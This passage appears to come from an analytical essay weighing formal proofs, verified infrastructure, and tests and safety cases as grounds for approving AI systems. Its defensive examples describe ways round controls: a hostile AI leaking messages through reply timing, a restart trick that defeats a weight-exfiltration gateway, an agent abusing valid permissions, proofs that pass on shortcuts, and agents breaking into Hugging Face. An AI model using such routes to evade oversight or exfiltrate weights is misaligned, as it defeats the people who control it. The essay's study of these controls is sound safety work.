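The DNA example therefore rules out requiring proof that sequences are harmless, but not requiring proof that synthesisers follow a list. Ammann's proposal falls between these two requirements, and biologists could test it on viruses whose effects they already know. Clearing even one virus that infects human cells would show that the method is unsound. The method could also be sound but of little use, if it blocked most harmless sequences.

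### Measuring the starting conditions

To predict exactly what a system will do, a modeller needs to know its exact initial state. Dickson argues that modellers cannot get this information about people. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one millionth of a human brain. The work took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the map by hand. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

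Ammann replies that a safety proof usually needs only a bound on the starting state. In the infusion pump model where the body retains 80 per cent of the drug each hour, the proof that the concentration never exceeds 5 milligrams per litre works from any starting value up to 5. The nurse therefore needs to know only that the patient starts at or below 5, which one blood test could establish. A patient who has just been given a large injection might start at 12, and would then take four hours to fall below 5 even with the pump switched off.

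A rough measurement is enough here because the body clears the drug, so differences between patients' starting levels shrink with time. In some other systems, initial differences grow. If the uncertainty doubles at every step, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the whole quantity after 20 steps, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. A sound model must then allow nearly every outcome, so the verifier can prove almost nothing. Ammann accepts this limit and says the approach suits domains where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate.

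The objection therefore rules out long-range guarantees in chaotic domains but is weak for pumps or power grids. Engineers can tell which kind of domain they have by measuring how fast the range of possible outcomes widens from the best available measurements, and comparing this with the time a *fallback*, a simple verified controller that takes over in an emergency, needs to make the system safe.

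### A small chance of error at every step

The error bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, gave a reassuring 99.1 per cent for a year of hourly pump decisions. It shrinks quickly when the world model is less reliable or the system acts more often, because the model has to be right at every step. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $n = 10{,}000$,

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

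A model that is right 99.99 per cent of the time at each step supports a guarantee of only 37 per cent over 10,000 steps. A controller that acts once a second takes that many steps in under three hours. Raising the guarantee to 99 per cent would require a per-step error $\varepsilon$ of about one in a million. The system may well do better than these lower limits, since many modelling errors are harmless, but the certificate gives no grounds for assuming that it will.

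Somebody also has to justify the value of $\varepsilon$, generally by comparing the world model with reality. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 observed steps without an error, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The observations must also resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. Advocates of verification criticise testing for these same weaknesses. If an adversary steers the system towards situations that the model gets wrong, the error rate in ordinary use will understate the danger. A proof can replace much of the testing of an AI system, but the guarantee about the world still depends on how well people have tested the world model. Advocates can fairly answer that developers could reuse one well-tested world model for many AI systems.

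Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying the system for a limited period and renewing the certificate before each new period. Renewal alone does not improve the overall guarantee. If operators divide the 10,000 steps into 100 periods of 100 steps, the guarantee is 99 per cent for each period but still 37 per cent for all of them together. A monitor helps by detecting when the world departs from the model and switching to a fallback in time. If it catches 99 of every 100 errors before they do harm, $\varepsilon$ effectively falls to one in a million and the overall guarantee rises to 99 per cent.

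The commenter who had attended the drafting workshop called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model of the world is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. Still, no proof can establish what share of errors a monitor catches, so that share has to be measured. Operators of power grids and other systems with good models could measure it by logging every observation that their model had ruled out, both in normal operation and while a hired team tries to mislead the system.

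### People as a set of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself be an AGI. They would instead have the verifier cover a set of possible behaviours. For the pump, the world model could let a nurse press any keys in any order. A proof could then show, without modelling the nurse's psychology, that the pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams in an hour whatever the nurse presses.

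The method becomes harder to apply when people can do more than press keys. Suppose the nurse attaches a bag of drug ten times as concentrated as its label shows, so that the pump delivers 100 milligrams instead of 10. If the set of behaviours includes this mistake, no pump can pass unless it can measure the concentration itself. Otherwise, the certificate depends on the assumption that nurses will not make the mistake.

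The problem is worse with chatbots, because the harm depends on what people do with the words. Dickson points out that a reply might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, and that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. A world model that allows for anything readers might do would rule out almost every useful reply. Ammann concedes this, and does not think the approach is promising for building safe chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

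Yet Ammann also says that the approach is meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and she would limit how much such an AI can communicate. If a proof shows that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. "The largest whole number of milligrams that keeps the concentration below 5" has a single right answer, but a letter to the patient's family has millions of acceptable versions, and a manipulative AI could choose among them. Where necessary, Ammann would limit the AI's freedom of choice instead of removing it.

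Commenters on the post noted that the AI might still convey extra information through the time it takes to reply. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of tasks with a provably correct and unique answer. Nobody gave an estimate, although researchers could get one by checking a sample of real tasks. If the fraction is small, the method protects people from manipulation mainly by preventing the AI from doing most valuable work.

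### Harm has no formal definition

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to write down which outcomes are unacceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague word and that people disagree about whether someone in a borderline case has suffered any. A rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid predicting consequences, but it would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

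Engineers can instead use a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with harm. Proxies tend to fail when a system optimises for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a hospital's records show that patients who rarely press the call button are usually doing well. Engineers specify that patients must call less than once a day on average, and ask an AI to choose sedative doses that satisfy this. The AI can do so by keeping everyone asleep. The records came from a ward where nobody was trying to reduce calls, so engineers could not have seen this problem in them. A proof that the doses meet the specification would still be valid, and a more capable AI would be more likely to find such a solution.

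The framework requires specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which removes the pressure to keep optimizing a proxy. An AI that has to keep calls below one a day gains nothing under that specification by reducing them to zero. But if it must also save staff time, it will look for the way to meet the limit that takes the least staff time, which may be sedation.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, in a comment Ammann quotes, goes further and argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because this would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty. Ammann replies that the approach doesn't need a complete definition of safety, because engineers can specify which states a particular system must avoid, such as a drug concentration above 5 milligrams per litre, without referring to human values. Dalrymple and colleagues add that safety is sometimes easier to define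 for a whole system than for its parts. For example, nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but engineers can define a collision.

Both sources also predict that AI will help by searching for surprising cases that a draft specification permits. On the ward, such a search might turn up the case of the permanently sleeping patients, and the engineers could then add a limit on sedation. But searching finds gaps one at a time and cannot show that none are left.

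Advocates point out that other approaches to AI safety also need a definition of good behaviour. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model on written principles, and Ammann notes that it is unclear how those principles translate into what the model does. A formal specification is easier to inspect and criticise. But tests have one advantage, because a person watching the ward can recognise a harm that nobody had thought to define.

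This objection defeats any requirement to certify that an AI system does no harm. It leaves room for a requirement to certify that a system stays within particular limits, as long as regulators don't treat those limits as a full account of safety. People could measure how much the limits leave out. One team would write a specification for a product, and a second would search for behaviour that satisfies it but that a panel of outsiders judges harmful. If the second team kept finding new cases after many revisions to the specification, a certificate for that product would be weak evidence that it is safe.

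### Whether AI can write the missing models

Dickson grants that AI will make proofs easier to find, but he doubts it will do the same for models and specifications, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. In his view, an AGI would be roughly equivalent to more experts, so he expects only a superintelligence to help decisively, and by then it would be too late.

Ammann expects help much sooner, from assistants that draft parts of a world model for experts to audit, much as coding assistants draft software. But her strongest figures are for proof, where success rates on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems for automated provers, rose from 26 to 63 per cent within a year. Automated proof has improved much further since, but Dickson had already conceded that part. On modelling, the small *Algebraic World Model* experiment supports his view, since its checkers rejected every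 invalid proof but missed all the errors that the researchers had planted in the models' rules. A better test would be to ask an AI to model a real plant from its documentation, then count how often the plant's sensor records, which the AI had not seen, fall outside what the model allows.

### Losing to systems without proofs

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a safety method has to compete on performance. He welcomes verified software wherever it works better than machine learning, but he doesn't expect it to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Developers will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and someone will still have to deal with the risks.

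He thinks restricting AI to the role of a tool would not last either. A user can turn the tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action, sends the answer to a robot and repeats.

These points count most against Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with verified code. In his comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro relies on their other option, an opaque network behind a *gate* that checks a proof of each solution before the solution can affect anything. The user's loop is harmless to the extent that the specification is good if the robot has such a gate, but the proofs make no difference if it has none. Omohundro acknowledges that the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate. He fears that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to do harm, so he wants the surrounding infrastructure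 to resist attack by any AI.

Competition is also a weaker argument against a law than against a voluntary standard. A company that pays for proofs when its rivals don't may lose customers to them, but a law that binds them all removes that disadvantage, at least within the country that passes it. Even if proofs become cheaper as developers reuse specifications and methods, users would be somewhat worse off, as patients with healthy kidneys are under the pump's lower dose cap. Companies could measure the loss for any given job by building one system with a certificate and one without, then comparing their price and performance. Such a comparison can't show whether other countries would adopt the same rule, which is a political question.

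### Where a requirement could apply

The commenter from the drafting workshop also complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but turn to the dangers of general AI when arguing that guarantees are necessary. The complaint is fair when it concerns a requirement for all powerful AI. The uses Ammann considers suitable include power grids, supply chains, and verified hardware and software. She argues that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, because secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI or person could do. This is a good reason to require certificates for the software that runs a power grid, but it does not show that anyone could certify the AI that might attack the grid.

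A mandatory certificate would amount to a ban on general-purpose chatbots, which Ammann leaves outside the approach. Tegmark and Omohundro would accept a ban on sufficiently powerful systems. Dalrymple and colleagues lend this some support by arguing that if nobody can model the world well enough to prove a system safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by other means either. But regulators often approve products whose safety nobody can ensure, such as drugs, when the evidence suggests that the benefits outweigh the risks. The argument for a ban therefore also needs the premise that a failure would be too catastrophic to risk on such evidence. That premise is much more plausible for an AI that could escape human control than for one that sometimes gives bad advice.

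## The case for proving the surrounding software instead of the model

Engineers can often state exactly what ordinary software must never do, but nobody can do this for a chatbot. For example, a decompression program must never write outside its own memory, and an operating system must never let one program alter another's data. Some researchers would therefore use formal proofs to certify the code, chips and networks around an AI model, but not the model itself. They add that AI has recently made such proofs practical.

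Suppose a company keeps a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, in a data centre with one outgoing connection. A gateway on that connection counts the bytes $c$ it has sent since midnight. It permits a transfer of $s$ bytes only if

$$c + s \le 10^9,$$

and then adds $s$ to $c$. The count starts each day at zero and no permitted transfer can raise it above $10^9$, so at most one gigabyte leaves per day. If the weights fill a terabyte, stealing them through the gateway takes 1,000 days. This proof doesn't mention the AI, so it holds even if the thief is the model.

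Code can still violate such a simple specification. If the gateway stores its numbers in 32 bits, any sum above 4,294,967,295 wraps round to start again from zero. Suppose the gateway has already counted 1,000 bytes and a thief requests a transfer of 4,294,967,000 more. The sum wraps round to 704, which is far below the limit, so the gateway lets more than four gigabytes out. A tester who tries only ordinary transfers will miss this, but an attempt to prove that the compiled code meets the specification will fail at the addition.

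However, a gigabyte can hold more than 100 million words, and the gateway lets fraudulent emails through as readily as honest ones. A proof about the gateway, or any other software around the model, does not prove how the model behaves.

Real infrastructure has serious flaws of its own. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a fault Claude found in Caliptra, a component that controls which firmware a chip may run. The fault could have let the chip run unverified firmware. Tegmark and Omohundro's compliant hardware would depend on a component like this working perfectly. Anthropic's researchers also found a bug in Linux's eBPF verifier, which inspects untrusted programs before they run in the kernel, much as Necula and Lee's checker did.

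Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a project in which RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the computers that run AI. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for data centres that could keep trained models safe from the most advanced state attackers. The design includes separate zones of computers, data diodes that let data flow in only one direction, and formally verified protocols for communication between the zones. It covers theft and tampering, for which engineers can write specifications much more easily than for harmful advice.

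### ARIA's change of plan

Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that set out to build AI with quantitative guarantees, has moved towards this view. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author on "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind what it calls a "gatekeeper", which checks each action the AI proposes.

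The programme had separate tracks for tools, machine learning and applications. The machine-learning track was meant to develop AI systems that could use the tools to write models and proofs. In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the track's second phase, shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the skills the programme needed would soon be developed without ARIA's money. He told colleagues he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed. The agency moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning to the tools.

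ARIA cancelled the track because it expected AI companies to do the same work anyway, not because it had found that gates don't work. It kept funding the tools that a gate would need.

In her thesis of May 2026, written as the programme's new director, Ammann considers timely international consensus on gates less likely than before, so the programme has changed again and now aims to make society more resilient instead. A gate restrains a dangerous AI only if whoever runs that AI installs one, whereas a verified firewall protects whoever installs it, even against an AI in a country that requires no gates. A water company can therefore benefit from a firewall without waiting for a treaty, though the firewall does not stop the AI from attacking somebody else.

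Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was such a firewall for connections between two points across the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to make these connections over dedicated wires, and moving to the internet has exposed them to attack. He also chose information technology because developers there learn quickly whether something works, and because he expected AI to change society sooner than he had once thought.

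The programme runs until the end of 2027. It starts with applications in cybersecurity and may later extend to hardware, energy and medical devices. Ammann looks for areas where mature systems could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. She argues that AI agents can now produce more in an hour than a human team once did in several months, and that people's ability to check this output has not kept up. Her example is a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

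ARIA also plans to give its tools away, partly so that AI companies can train models with them. Dalrymple says a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the code has to be right in every case. That holds only if the specification is right, since the research swarm's shortcuts passed Lean's checks.

Ammann leaves open how much AI can contribute, because this depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. A checker gives no protection if a hostile AI also writes the specification and leaves out the case it wants to exploit.

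### What verified software used to cost

The standard example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the machine and keeps other programs apart. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of verified C per person-year. At that rate, a program of 300,000 lines would take about 690 person-years.

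Verifying seL4 was worth the effort because so much other software can depend on it. If the kernel keeps programs apart, an engineer can run a faulty or hostile program in one compartment without endangering the others. The engineer doesn't have to verify that program, or even know what it does.

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), from the US defence research agency DARPA, tried this on real vehicles. Its red teams, attackers hired to find weaknesses, worked on systems including a helicopter, where they started with control of a non-critical part of the computer and tried to reach the flight controls. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

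A failed attack is only a test, and a better team might have succeeded. But it adds evidence that the seL4 proof can't, because the attackers faced the real machine, including the hardware and code that no proof covered. ARIA also has an institutional interest in the example, since Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was its incoming chief executive when Dalrymple cited the programme. The trials support verifying small, critical components, but they aren't evidence that verifying all the helicopter's software by hand would have been practical.

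### How far AI has cut the cost

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) argues that AI will make formal verification mainstream. Kleppmann considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI tries again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

Results at the time varied widely by language. In a 2025 benchmark that Tegmark helped to write, language models received formal specifications and had to produce code with a proof that it met them. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny passes much of the proof work to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model generally has to write more of the proof itself. The three sets also contained different problems, so the gaps are not due to the difficulty of the languages alone.

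Closed American models that answer without a separate reasoning stage have since made little progress on part of the Lean set, and open-weight models have improved slightly. These results understate what AI can now do, because an agent that runs the checker, reads the errors and revises its proof does much better than a model given one attempt. Recent large projects rely on such agents.

One of these projects allows a rare cost comparison. Inc. Russia reports that a tool by Chuyue Sun and colleagues verified the Signal messaging app's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A comparable task had taken three specialists five months. If each specialist cost $10,000 a month, the manual work cost $150,000, at least 300 times as much. Verifying a protocol for the first time could cost more if the tool benefited from knowing what the specialists had proved.

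Investors expect a market for this work. Sun has joined the startup &Truth, which has raised $70 million, and its competitor Harmonic has raised $295 million. Established companies have been slower. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, but its engineers update the library cautiously because the audits take so long. A change to verified code can invalidate its proof, so for software that changes every week, the work of repairing proofs may matter more than the work of writing the first one.

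### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a verification firm, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Many programs use libraries like these to read images, unpack files and process documents from untrusted sources.

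The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library has one or more entry points, small programs that pass the input to the library's code. Anthropic turned what the fuzz tests check into a specification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a proof must show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or the failure of an assertion (a condition that the programmer expects to hold at a certain point). Claude proved this for 239 entry points.

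The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can cover almost none of them. Anthropic could still reuse the fuzz tests because they already defined what should never happen, which spared Claude much of the work of deciding what to prove.

The proofs are about compiled programs for RISC-V, an open processor design. As with Necula and Lee's method, the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, because if it introduced a bug, the proof about its output would fail. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs. Most servers, though, use Intel-compatible or Arm processors. The proofs don't cover the same source code compiled for those processors, because the compiled program is different.

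Anthropic says the work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the size in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion lines. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof and comes to about 750,000 lines per entry point. Reading 180 million lines at one line a second, day and night, would take almost six years. Trust in the result therefore has to rest on the checker, the specifications, and the models of the processor and operating system, all of which people can inspect.

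Despite their length, these proofs establish less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel's code matches its specification. The new theorems only rule out crashes and similar faults, so an XML parser that ignored its input and returned an empty document would satisfy them. The lean-zip theorem, that decompression restores the original file, is much closer to what users want from a compression program.

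#### The bugs

When Claude couldn't prove an entry point safe, the reason was sometimes a real bug. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, puts the number of hidden bugs in the hundreds and describes several:

- In a decompression program, a counter could fall below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory. An unsigned counter that drops below zero wraps round to its largest value, so the program may act as if it had billions of bytes of space left.
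- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 megabytes, and only with more than two gigabytes of memory available.
- One program could read outside its permitted memory after a particular sequence of operations on files.
- libexpat, a widely used XML parser, had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let a user get round a restriction on loading files.

The image decoder shows both a strength and a weakness of the method. Fuzzers would hardly ever reach this fault because they favour small inputs, which run faster. But if Anthropic had set the limit at 32 megabytes instead of 64, a valid proof could have certified the decoder with the fault still in it. Users would then have been safe only if something else rejected files above that limit.

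Claude also patched bugs and produced new proofs for the repaired software. This is better than a bug report, because the proof shows that the patch removed every failure of the specified type within the stated limits. A patch can still break something the specification doesn't mention, such as the colours of an image.

#### What the proofs assume

The proofs treat each program as a single-threaded static binary, which does one thing at a time and contains all its library code. They also assume a fixed amount of memory and a particular description of how Linux behaves. Many server programs run several threads at once, and the proofs don't rule out errors that arise only when two threads use the same memory.

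Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications it failed to prove, and trusted components that it hadn't released before. It invites outsiders to check them. Anthropic sells the AI that wrote the proofs and Theorem works in verification, so both gain if people believe the result. A sceptic can rerun the checker on the published proofs rather than take the companies' word for it, but would still have to judge whether the model of Linux is right.

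According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to make verifying critical components substantially cheaper. So AI has made it feasible to prove a basic property of many existing libraries, but cost remains an obstacle. Another company could test the claim by verifying an unfamiliar library and publishing the full cost, including staff time and failed attempts.

### When the specification is wrong

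Suppose the gateway keeps its daily count in memory that is erased when the power goes off. An AI reads the code, writes the specification that the count never exceeds $10^9$, and produces a valid proof of it. A thief who can restart the gateway once a minute resets the count each time and removes a gigabyte per minute. Stealing the terabyte of weights then takes about 17 hours instead of 1,000 days.

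The error was to treat the program's count as the number of bytes that had actually left the building, which was what people cared about. When the same AI writes the model of the code, the specification and the proof, it can easily end up proving only that the program behaves as written.

In a popular demonstration, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software kit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real, and think formalisation finds bugs well because it forces people and models to state their assumptions. But they argue that such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct, and that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime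 Verification, sells this expertise, though other evidence supports their argument.

The best of this evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment on logic bugs, which Help Net Security reports. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, in the database SQLite and three libraries for images and compression. In one set of trials they also supplied the rule the program was supposed to obey, while in the other the model had to infer it from the code.

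| Method | Bugs found when given the rule | Bugs found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 21 | 8 |
| Agentic code review | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution | 2 confirmed | 0 |
| Fuzzing | 1 | 0 |

The proofs in this experiment were informal arguments that no checker confirmed. Even so, the method that found every bug with the rule supplied missed 13 of 21 without it. Some recent Claude models could recall most of the older bugs from training, which may have inflated the scores. Recall would probably have helped most in the trials without the rule, so the true gap may be larger.

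Much existing software has no precise written specification. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that this is true of Python. Its manual covers normal use but leaves out many unusual cases, so in practice CPython, its main implementation, defines the language. They had AI agents rewrite CPython's functions in Lean, line by line, and prove theorems about the copies. The agents wrote 613,318 lines and produced 418 bug reports. Ordinary code can trigger about 55 of the bugs, crashing Python or corrupting its memory.

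Here the theorems are about the Lean copies, so someone also has to establish that each copy matches the C code. The agents test every copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviews the work. This is sensible, but the tests can't cover every input, because a function that takes three 64-bit numbers has about $6 \times 10^{57}$ of them. A copy could pass every test and still differ from the original in a rare case, and then a theorem about the copy would not apply to Python. The project has so far covered 16 per cent of CPython in this way.

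Anthropic and Theorem avoided this gap by working on the compiled code. The CPython project, in return, can state theorems about what functions compute, which a guarantee against crashes does not cover. A regulator who asks for "formally verified" software could receive either kind of guarantee. Keles complains that people use the phrase for many different things and says hearing it does not give him much confidence in a system, though he is very optimistic about the technology.

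June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that developers may get a false sense of security if AI writes the specifications too. Klein was first author of the original paper on the seL4 proof, so he is not a sceptic about verification. In a 2026 paper on Ammann's further reading list, the computer scientist Shuvendu Lahiri calls formalising people's intentions a "grand challenge" for reliable coding with AI agents.

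Will Wilson, the chief executive of the testing company Antithesis, says in the same Inc. Russia article that his firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more flaws in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in this claim, and without details of the flaws, outsiders can't tell whether the specification, an assumption or an unverified part was at fault. The lean-zip crash is better documented, and it came from a part of the program that no theorem covered. Both cases suggest that developers should keep testing software after they verify it.

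Ammann accepts that as verification grows, trust shifts to the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools to help people audit these, for example by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions. For the gateway, such a tool might identify a restart as an edge case, and an engineer could then store the count in permanent memory.

The objection is also weaker for some properties than for others. "Never crash" and "never write outside your own memory" mean much the same for an image decoder as for a parser, so experts can write such a rule once, examine it closely and reuse it hundreds of times. Rules about who may see a patient's records differ between hospitals, and an AI can't find the right rule in the code if the programmers got it wrong. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that goes wrong once people use an application.

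How much protection the reusable rules give depends on how attackers get in. Security researchers could take a year's worth of real break-ins and count how many exploited a violation of a standard memory rule, how many exploited a violation of a rule specific to one product, and how many used a stolen password or a deceived employee. Proofs like Anthropic's would prevent a large share of attacks if most break-ins were of the first kind, but if most relied on stolen passwords or deceived employees, even perfect software would not stop them.

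### What a model can do without breaking the rules

Verified infrastructure isolates an AI model much as the helicopter's kernel isolates a compromised program. The kernel prevents the program from accessing the flight controls' memory. But if engineers let the program send steering commands that the flight controls act on, a hostile program can steer the helicopter without breaking the isolation.

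People give AI agents permission to change things because they want them to do useful work. Suppose a hospital runs an agent on a verified operating system, behind a verified firewall, and gives it a password for editing prescriptions. If the agent changes a dose from 10 milligrams to 100, every certificate still holds, because the password is valid, no program writes outside its memory and the message uses an approved connection. Adding a verified limit on doses would stop this error, but it would not stop the agent from prescribing 10 milligrams of the wrong drug.

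This limits what a legal requirement based on this approach could achieve. A regulator could demand certificates for the gateways, kernels and firmware of an AI data centre well before anyone can certify a large model. The certificates would make it harder to steal the weights or take over the machines. The regulator would still need evidence about the agent itself to decide whether the hospital may trust the agent with prescriptions.

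## The case for approval on tests, audits and safety cases

A hospital can measure how often an AI agent prescribes the wrong drug without understanding how the agent's neural network works. It can run the agent on old cases where doctors know the right answer, then have the agent draft prescriptions for a pharmacist to check, and count the errors. Drug regulators rely on similar evidence, and developers and most auditors now judge AI systems in much the same way.

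Approval based on tests, audits and safety cases works for existing systems, including the large language models that Tegmark and Omohundro's rule would keep out of use. It also covers properties that nobody can write in a formal language. For example, a person can read a letter to a patient's family and judge whether it misleads them. Regulators can still count a proof about part of a system as evidence alongside the tests and audits. When Anthropic sketched possible safety cases in 2024, it thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but it still wanted a clear, checkable argument, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

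### How a safety case is built

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Before making any claims, safety engineers draw a boundary around the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that too narrow a boundary leaves some risks unaddressed, while too wide a boundary makes designers responsible for things they can't control. The hospital, for example, would have to decide whether its system includes the nurse who attaches the bag of medicine.

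Suppose the hospital claims that its agent is acceptably safe for prescribing painkillers, through infusion pumps, to adults with healthy kidneys. It could support this with four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams an hour, whatever the agent requests | A formal proof about the pump's software | An update replaces the verified software |
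| These patients tolerate 10 milligrams an hour | Clinical trials | The ward admits a patient with undiagnosed kidney disease |
| The agent picks the wrong drug in fewer than 3 of 10,000 prescriptions | Old cases and a supervised trial | New patients differ from those in the trial |
| Pharmacists catch most wrong prescriptions in time | Drills with planted errors | Pharmacists check less carefully once they trust the agent |

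The proof supports only the first of the four claims. If reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each claim, the chance that at least one is false is at most $4 \times 5 = 20$ per cent, so they can be at least 80 per cent confident in the whole case. Making the first claim practically certain raises that minimum only to 85 per cent, and a proof raises it most when it replaces the weakest evidence in the case.

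Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence. The others include experiments, expert judgement, data from use, and studies of a model's inner workings. In aerospace and nuclear power, where engineers build to a precise specification, safety cases can rely heavily on design checks and proofs. AI developers, by contrast, discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it.

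A supplier may also update the model without the hospital's consent. The supervised trial would then have tested an agent the hospital no longer uses, whereas the proof about the pump would still hold because it never depended on the model. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating their safety cases with new measurements.

### What developers do now

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.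 The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, so they set no condition for deployment.

OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs could serve as a model for approval based on safety cases. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. No program can confirm that a safety case is convincing in the way that one can check a formal proof, so a developer needs people whose job is to look for flaws in the case.

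OpenAI has also begun to admit outsiders. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
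- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

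OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, describes different safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Other developers may work differently. Experts in the study *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) mostly knew of in-house frameworks, and the study found current standards inconsistent and largely private. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that progress has outpaced several risk management practices. It wants to help developers agree on better ones, without mandating them.

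### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials of a system and see no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This equals 5 per cent when

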